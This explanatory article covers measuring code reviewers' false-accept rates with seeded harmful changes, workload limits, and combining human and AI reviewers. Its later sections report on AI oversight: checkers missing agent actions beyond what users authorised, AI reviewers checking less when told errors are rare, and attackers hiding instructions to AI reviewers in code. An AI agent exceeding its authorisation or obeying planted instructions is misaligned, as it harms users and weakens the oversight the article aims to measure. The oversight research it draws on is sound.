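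The measurement also needs enough harmless changes to show how often reviewers wrongly reject them, which counts as a false alarm. The US Department of Defense's *Nondestructive Evaluation System Reliability Assessment* (2009), a handbook on finding flaws in aircraft parts and other equipment, recommends testing at least three times as many sound places as flawed ones. An ordinary review queue has plenty of harmless changes, but somebody must check which of the rejected ones were really harmless. The handbook also suggests at least 100 chances for a false alarm if the rate must be below 1%. That is too few to show that the rate is below 1%, because 100 changes without a false alarm are still consistent with a rate of 3%.

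### Analysing the results

The team should write down its definitions, sample size and main comparisons before it inserts the first seeded change. This keeps the team from trying several definitions of harm and reporting the most flattering one. Shen and colleagues publicly filed such a plan for their main experiment and later listed where they had departed from it.

The first result is the plain false-accept rate for each kind of harm, with a 95% range. If reviewers approved *x* of *n* seeded changes, the Wilson formula gives a range that works even for small samples:

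[*x* + 1.92 ± 1.96 × √(*x*(*n* − *x*)/*n* + 0.96)] / (*n* + 3.84)

In *From Verification Failures*, an AI auditor missed 2 of 12 planted defects on its first attempts, or 17%. With so few defects, the true miss rate could plausibly be between 5% and 45%.

The next step is to break down the results by difficulty. Suppose reviewers approve 10% of the easy harmful changes, 30% of the medium ones and 60% of the hard ones. With equal numbers of each, the overall rate is 33%. If past incidents and rechecks suggest that half of real harmful changes are hard, 30% are medium and 20% are easy, the rate for that mix is 41%.

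To estimate the effect of workload, the team can extend the logistic regression described earlier:

ln[*F* / (1 − *F*)] = *a* + *b* × workload + *c* × difficulty + *u* + *v*

Here *u* is an effect for the reviewer and *v* is an effect for the seeded change. The model treats both as random draws from normal distributions centred on zero, so it can account for unusually careful reviewers and unusually obscure faults without estimating each one independently. If workload is 0 on quiet days and 1 on busy days, a *b* of 0.77 means that a busy day multiplies the odds of approving a harmful change by about 2.2, which would raise an approval rate of 20% to 35%. The model can't estimate *v* unless several reviewers judge each seeded change.

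The model's rate for a typical reviewer can also differ from the team's average. If a typical reviewer approves 20% of harmful changes and *u* has a standard deviation of 1, the average across reviewers is about 24%, because careless reviewers raise it more than careful ones lower it. The model is best for comparing workloads, but the plain rates are better for reporting what share of harmful changes the team approves.

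### A detection curve borrowed from crack inspection

A single detection rate hides the difference between large and small flaws, so people who inspect metal parts have long drawn a probability-of-detection curve, which shows the chance of finding a crack of each size. The Defense Department's handbook says the aim is to learn the largest crack that an inspection can miss. The smallest crack it can find is less important, because finding one small crack by luck doesn't make an aircraft safe.

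Each inspection gives only a hit or a miss, so the curve has to come from a model. Sorting cracks into size groups and calculating a hit rate for each is inefficient, according to Statistical Engineering's *How hit/miss models work*. Narrow groups contain too few cracks for a precise rate, and wide groups combine cracks of different sizes. Fitting one smooth curve uses all the data at once.

Code has no crack length, but the experts' difficulty score can take its place. This made-up example uses

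ln[*D* / (1 − *D*)] = 4 − 0.6 × difficulty

for the chance *D* of catching a harmful change on a quiet day, and subtracts a further 0.8 on a busy one. The false-accept rate is 1 − *D*.

| Difficulty | False-accept rate, quiet day | False-accept rate, busy day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 7% |
| 3 | 10% | 20% |
| 5 | 27% | 45% |
| 8 | 69% | 83% |

Reviewers catch 90% of harmful changes up to a difficulty of 3.0 on a quiet day, but only up to 1.7 on a busy day. These limits are more useful to a team than a single average because they show which faults need another safeguard.

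The handbook recommends at least 60 flaws, evenly spaced in size, for a hit-or-miss curve and says 120 give a much more precise curve. Flaws that everyone finds or everyone misses add little information, and people tend to include too many large flaws because small ones are hard to make. Seeded code changes probably have the same bias, since obvious faults are easier to invent and confirm than subtle ones.

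For a fair curve, the handbook says to choose inspectors at random from everyone who does the job, never only the best, and to keep them from becoming familiar with the test pieces. The same rules apply to reviewers and seeded changes.

The comparison is limited because difficulty, unlike crack length, is a matter of opinion, and two experts may disagree about it. ASTM also warns that the results are valid only if the model represents the data adequately. A smooth curve will fit badly if only some reviewers know a domain rule, because they may catch nearly every breach while the others catch none. In that case, the team should draw a separate curve for each group.

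### Signs that the measurement has failed

Some failures leave no obvious trace. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) describes a healthcare platform's audit that stopped running without reporting a failure. Another report calculated its pass rate only from checks that had produced a result, which left missing checks out of the total.

The same thing can happen here when a reviewer passes a seeded change to a colleague or lets it expire. Suppose a team plants 323 changes and has decisions on 290, 87 of them approvals. Reviewers approved 30% of the changes with recorded decisions, but the rate for all 323 could be anywhere from 27% to 37%, depending on the 33 missing decisions. Every seeded change needs a recorded outcome, even if that outcome is "no decision".

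| Sign | Likely problem | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers reject harmless seeded changes more often than ordinary harmless ones | They can recognise seeded changes, perhaps from the timing, account or style | Find and remove the clue, then discard the affected results |
| Later reviewers catch a seeded change much more often than earlier ones | Colleagues are talking about it | Retire the change and use each one fewer times |
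| Reviewers catch nearly all the seeded changes, or almost none | The changes are too easy or too hard | Replace some with changes of middling difficulty |
| Many rejections don't identify the planted fault | Reviewers are objecting to something else in the change | Report both rates and tidy up the seeded changes |
| Reviewers convincingly argue that a seeded change is harmless | The experts mislabelled it | Have new experts recheck every change of that kind |
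| One or two seeded changes account for much of the difference between workloads | The bands contain different faults | Assign the same changes to both bands at random |
| A seeded change reaches a running system | The lock has failed | Undo the change, tell those affected and stop until the cause is clear |

Ferris and Bonilla's operator tested her checks by recreating the failures they were supposed to catch. A team can do the same before the trial starts by giving a colleague who knows about it a few seeded changes to approve, reject, reassign and ignore. The log is ready for real reviewers only if it records all four outcomes correctly.

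## Using the rate to set workload limits and choose reviewers

A team that knows its false-accept rate at several workloads can estimate how many harmful changes get through each day, and use that to decide how many changes one person should review. It can also compare a workload limit with alternatives, such as a second reviewer or an AI reviewer.

### A daily limit for one reviewer

The number of escapes depends on the rate at the reviewer's actual workload:

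expected escapes = changes reviewed × prevalence × false-accept rate at that workload

Suppose 1% of changes are harmful. A reviewer who judges 40 changes a day and approves 20% of the harmful ones lets through 40 × 0.01 × 0.20 = 0.08 harmful changes a day, or one every two and a half working weeks. If the same reviewer judges 120 changes a day and approves 40% of the harmful ones, 0.48 get through a day, or about one every two working days. Tripling the volume increases the number of harmful changes approved sixfold because the false-accept rate also doubles.

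To set a limit, the team decides how many escapes it can tolerate and finds the highest workload that keeps escapes within that number. In this example, the false-accept rate rises by 2.5 percentage points for every 10 extra changes a day.

| Changes a day | False-accept rate | Escapes a day | Harmful changes caught a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 20% | 0.08 | 0.32 |
| 70 | 27.5% | 0.19 | 0.51 |
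| 120 | 40% | 0.48 | 0.72 |
| 180 | 55% | 0.99 | 0.81 |
| 240 | 70% | 1.68 | 0.72 |

A team that tolerates one escape per reviewer per week, or 0.2 a day, should set the limit at about 70 changes a day. If it wrongly assumed the rate stayed at 20%, it would set the limit at 100 and get 0.35 escapes a day.

Dangerous changes may require a lower limit. Suppose they make up 0.1% of all changes, reviewers miss them as often as other harmful changes, and the team tolerates missing only one a year. The limit then falls to 24 changes a day.

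A limit can let more harmful changes through if the remaining changes go in without review. Suppose 120 changes arrive each day and the reviewer stops after 70. The other 50 contain 0.5 harmful changes on average, so a total of 0.69 escape each day, compared with 0.48 if the overworked reviewer had judged all 120. The limit helps only if the remaining changes wait or go to another reviewer. If they would go in unread, the reviewer should keep going until the number of harmful changes caught stops rising, which in this example happens at 180 a day.

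Real estimates are much less certain than these. If reviewers approve 28 of 100 seeded changes at a workload of 70, the true rate could plausibly be from 20% to 37%. If the prevalence is also uncertain, say between 0.5% and 2%, expected escapes could range from 0.07 to 0.5 a day. The safest approach is to start with a low limit and raise it as more results come in.

### How often AI reviewers are wrong

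Many teams would rather add an AI reviewer than limit anyone's workload. Shen and colleagues measured both error rates for three Claude models on 90 Django patches that passed tests, of which 55 were wrong and 35 correct. The models could read the code and could write and run their own tests. An effort setting controlled how much work they did before answering.

| Model | False-accept rate at low, medium and high effort | False-reject rate at low, medium and high effort | Cost per review at high effort |
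|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 67%, 47%, 45% | 6%, 6%, 6% | 12 cents |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 65%, 60%, 49% | 6%, 9%, 9% | 4.7 cents |
| Haiku 5.5 | 78%, 64%, 51% | 6%, 20%, 11% | 0.8 cents |

Even the best setting accepted 45% of the wrong patches. When harmful changes are rare, a false-reject rate of 6% also means that most rejections are false alarms. Among 1,000 changes of which 10 are harmful, Opus at high effort would reject about 5 harmful changes and 57 harmless ones. If only one rejection in eleven is for a harmful change, developers may start to ignore rejections, as doctors do with irrelevant alerts. However, 18 of the 27 false rejections in the study pointed to a real defect that the official fix also has.

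In 111 of the 290 reviews that accepted a wrong patch, the AI's comments described the defect that made it wrong, and in another 64 they described part of it. The AI was instructed to fail a patch only for an unmet requirement or a functional defect that matters, so accepting a wrong patch was defensible where the problem report did not clearly require the missing behaviour. AI models also classified the comments, and no person checked the classifications.

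Still, a team should have someone read the AI's comments on changes it accepts. Opus at high effort accepted 25 wrong patches but described the defect in its comments on 14 of them. If a person had rejected those 14, the false-accept rate would have fallen from 45% to 20%. It is unknown how many correct patches a person reading the comments would have wrongly rejected, because Shen and colleagues did not classify the comments on correct patches that the AI accepted.

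The rates may differ on a company's private code. When asked to write the official fixes from the problem reports alone, Opus reproduced many of them, presumably because it had seen them in training. Remembering the fixes did not make it a better reviewer. At high effort, it accepted 57% of the wrong patches for problems whose fix it fully remembered and 31% for those whose fix it partly remembered, though the problems may have differed in difficulty.

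An AI reviewer may also check less if it is told that errors are rare. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) reports an experiment in which Claude Sonnet 5.5 checked AI-written briefs, not code. In 96% of reviews it looked up either nothing or all nine items, and it switched from nothing to everything when the error rate in its instructions rose from 2% to 5%. When the true rate was 30%, it made about seven fewer lookups per brief if the instructions gave the rate as 3% than if they gave the true rate. The instructions also penalized checking, so the switch could come at a different error rate in other settings. A team should test an AI reviewer with the exact instructions it plans to use.

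AI reviewers also miss many of the things people object to. Yang and colleagues collected 1,962 valid concerns that human reviewers had raised about changes to AI agents' instruction files, then gave the same changes to three AI reviewers, which found only 1.3% to 3.9% of the concerns. People often objected that an instruction was unnecessary, out of date or factually wrong, whereas the AI reviewers commented more on how the file was organised. The AI reviewers had no web access, which made outdated facts hard to notice. The result doesn't show how many problems the AI reviewers found that people had missed.

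### What a person adds to an automated check

The false-accept rate that matters for a second check is its rate on harmful items that got past the first one. Anthropic's study of permission prompts, in which each tester saw one dangerous command, makes it possible to calculate this. Its published totals give the full breakdown:

| | Checker blocked it | Checker allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
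| Person refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

People refused 13.6% of all dangerous commands, but only 6 of the 116 that the checker allowed, or about 5% (95% range 2% to 11%). Someone who relied on the overall rate would expect them to refuse about 16 of those 116.

Of 1,053 dangerous commands, 110 (10.4%) got past both the checker and people. Multiplying the two miss rates, 11.0% for the checker and 86.4% for people, underestimates this share at 9.5%. The estimate is close only because people caught so little.

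Multiplying two checks' error rates is much less accurate when both checks are fairly good. In Shen and colleagues' experiment, Opus at medium effort accepted 26 of the 55 wrong patches and Haiku at high effort accepted 28. Multiplying those rates gives an estimate that both would accept 24% of the wrong patches, but they both accepted 38% (21 patches). Haiku accepted 51% of all the wrong patches but 81% of those that Opus had accepted.

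The correct formula is

share missed by both = A's miss rate × B's miss rate on what A missed

B's overall miss rate can replace the last term only if the two checks' misses are unrelated, and they rarely are, because some faults are hard for everyone to find. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) adds that AI models' misses are also related when a model reviews code written by another of the same family, because the two have similar training and so similar blind spots. Without a separate statement of what the code should do, the reviewer can only compare the code with itself.

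An automated check also changes the reviewer's queue. If it removes 55% of harmful changes and few harmless ones, the share of harmful changes in the queue falls from 1% to about 0.5%, and people tend to miss more when harm is rarer. Reviewers may also relax because they know a check has already run. Anthropic's testers saw every command, including those the checker would have blocked, so the study can't show how they would have done if they had seen only the commands it let through. To find out, a team has to measure its reviewers on seeded changes that have already passed the automated check.

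### Comparing the options

The table compares several ways to handle the same 120 changes a day, 1% of them harmful, again assuming that reviewers' false-accept rate rises with workload. "Unrelated misses" means a reviewer misses 40% of the harmful changes that got past an earlier check, the usual rate at that workload. "Related misses" means the reviewer misses 70% of them, which is still lower than the 81% and 95% in the two studies above.

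| Option | Changes people read a day | Escapes a day, unrelated misses | Escapes a day, related misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 120 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Two reviewers, 60 changes each | 120 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Three reviewers, 40 changes each | 120 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Two reviewers who both read everything | 240 | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| An AI reviewer that misses 45%, then one person | 113 | 0.22 | 0.38 |
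| Authors catch half of the harm, then one reviewer | 120 | 0.24 | 0.42 |
| One person reads the riskiest 12, the rest go in unread | 12 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| One person reads the riskiest 12, an AI reviewer checks the rest | 12 | 0.31 | 0.31 |

Two reviewers can do better by splitting the changes than by both reading everything. Splitting takes half the work, and if the reviewers tend to miss the same problems, it also lets less harm through. Reading everything twice leads to fewer escapes only if the second reader misses less than 62.5% of what the first missed. That is more likely if the second reader has different expertise, such as security.

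The last two rows use an illustration from Adams and colleagues, in which the riskiest 10% of changes include 60% of those that cause incidents. A person who reads only those 12 changes can take far more care over each. But the other 108 contain 40% of the harm, so they need another check. If an AI reviews the rest, one person reading 12 changes does about as well as two people reading 60 each. This assumes the risk score is as good at finding harmful changes in general as it is at finding those that cause incidents, and that the AI is no worse at catching the harmful changes that the score ranked as safe.

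Developers tend to favour more work by authors. Newman and colleagues interviewed 24 developers at Microsoft and received 2,590 usable survey responses there. About 640 people answered the questions about ways to make reviewing easier. They marked what they had used or seen, then chose up to two that had helped most. These are some of the results:

| Practice | Had used or seen it | Chose it as one of the most helpful |
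|---|---|---|
| Authors review their own change before submitting it | 41% | 27% |
| Authors explain what the change is for and why they made certain decisions | 36% | 26% |
| The team documents unwritten knowledge about the code | 40% | 19% |
| Management encourages or rewards reviewing | 27% | 16% |
| Changes must be ready, for example with a successful build, before review | 41% | 15% |
| The team blocks very large or complex changes | 18% | 11% |
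| The team assigns more people or hours to reviewing | 31% | 11% |
| Reviewers get training or sessions to share knowledge | 12% | 10% |

A practice that few teams had tried could not get many votes. Only 12% of respondents had seen reviewer training, but roughly four in five of that group chose it as one of the most helpful practices. Assigning more people or hours was more than twice as common, but only about a third of the respondents who had seen it chose it.

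The survey measured opinions about what makes reviewing easier, not how many harmful changes people approved. Explanations from authors could make reviewers less accurate, as incomplete explanations seemed to do in Kaufman and Murali's experiment. A team could test a self-review rule by applying it to a random half of AI-written changes and having experts check a sample from each half for harmful changes.

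AI review did not appear to solve the problem of volume. Developers who used it reported slightly more difficulty keeping up than those who didn't, perhaps because overloaded reviewers are more likely to turn to AI. Yet 78% said AI had improved the quality of their reviews and 4% said it had made them worse, though 54% said AI comments missed one or more important issues at least half the time.

### Whether to keep human approval

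Organisations disagree about whether people should approve AI-written changes. Newman and colleagues cite guidelines from OWASP, a software security organisation, and Debian, a version of the Linux operating system, that require human review of every change. They also quote the company StrongDM, which tells its agents that people must not review code.

Monperrus (2026), in *The End of Code Review*, argues against mandatory human review. He writes that properly scrutinizing AI-written code takes too much effort, so people approve it because it looks right and passes its tests. Agents also produce more changes while people's capacity to review them stays the same. He proposes that a separate agent review most changes, and that people approve only those that are high-risk, involve new architecture or fall under regulation.

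The high false-accept rates in studies of people support Monperrus's first argument, but they don't show that AI reviewers would do better on the same changes. He supports his claims about agents' ability partly with their SWE-bench scores, which count every patch that passes the tests as a success, although roughly one in five of those patches is wrong. He accepts that an AI reviewer may miss defects and suggests requiring several agents to agree before a change goes in. Requiring both Opus and Haiku to approve would still have let through 38% of the wrong patches and would have rejected up to 17% of the correct ones. Models from different companies might share fewer blind spots. Monperrus also acknowledges that an attacker could hide instructions to an AI reviewer in the code, and that no complete defence exists.

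Accountability is one reason to keep people involved. GitLab's *The Pentagon wants to know who checks code when AI writes it* describes a US Department of War instruction, effective September 8, 2026, that treats AI-written code as unverified. The instruction requires a person to approve changes to functions that are critical for security or safety, and holds developers fully accountable for the code. GitLab sells software for managing such approvals. An approval identifies who is responsible, but it doesn't show that this person understood the change. A named owner could answer for the result without approving every change. To prevent harm, the approval has to lower the number of escapes, which a team can measure.

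People may also have information about the request that an automated check lacks. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that an earlier version of its checker had missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what users had authorised. In most of the misses it examined, the checker detected the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. For instance, a request to clean up a pull request is not permission to overwrite its history. Users know what they meant, but that helps only if they read the prompt and act on it. Yan's participants often approved actions they had earlier ruled out. Asking people a specific question when their intent is unclear to the checker may work better than showing them every command.

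The argument from high stakes depends on how many dangerous changes a reviewer catches after the automated checks. Suppose one in 1,000 high-stakes changes that pass those checks is dangerous, a careful review takes 10 minutes, and a reviewer's time costs $100 an hour.

| Share of the remaining dangerous changes that the reviewer catches | Reviews per catch | Cost per catch |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20,000 | $333,000 |
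| 50% | 2,000 | $33,000 |

Even a reviewer who misses 95% of dangerous changes is worth paying for if one such change would cost millions, but that reviewer is a poor safeguard. The team would gain more by giving reviewers of high-stakes changes fewer items and better information, then measuring whether they catch more.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, object both to dropping human oversight and to assuming that it works. They argue that long use of AI weakens the skills and attention that overseers need, so a reviewer who is good today may become worse. Relying on old measurements is therefore risky. But dropping review could also weaken those skills, along with people's knowledge of the code. One developer told Newman and colleagues that reviewing was their main way of understanding what was happening in the product. The developer would keep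 that benefit even if they caught few harmful changes.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating overseers, training them to recognise fatigue and adding deliberate pauses at important decisions. Their position paper does not test whether these measures reduce errors in code review. A team that already uses seeded changes could test rotation by randomly assigning some reviewers to alternate between weeks of reviewing and weeks of writing code, then comparing their false-accept rates with those of reviewers who never switch.
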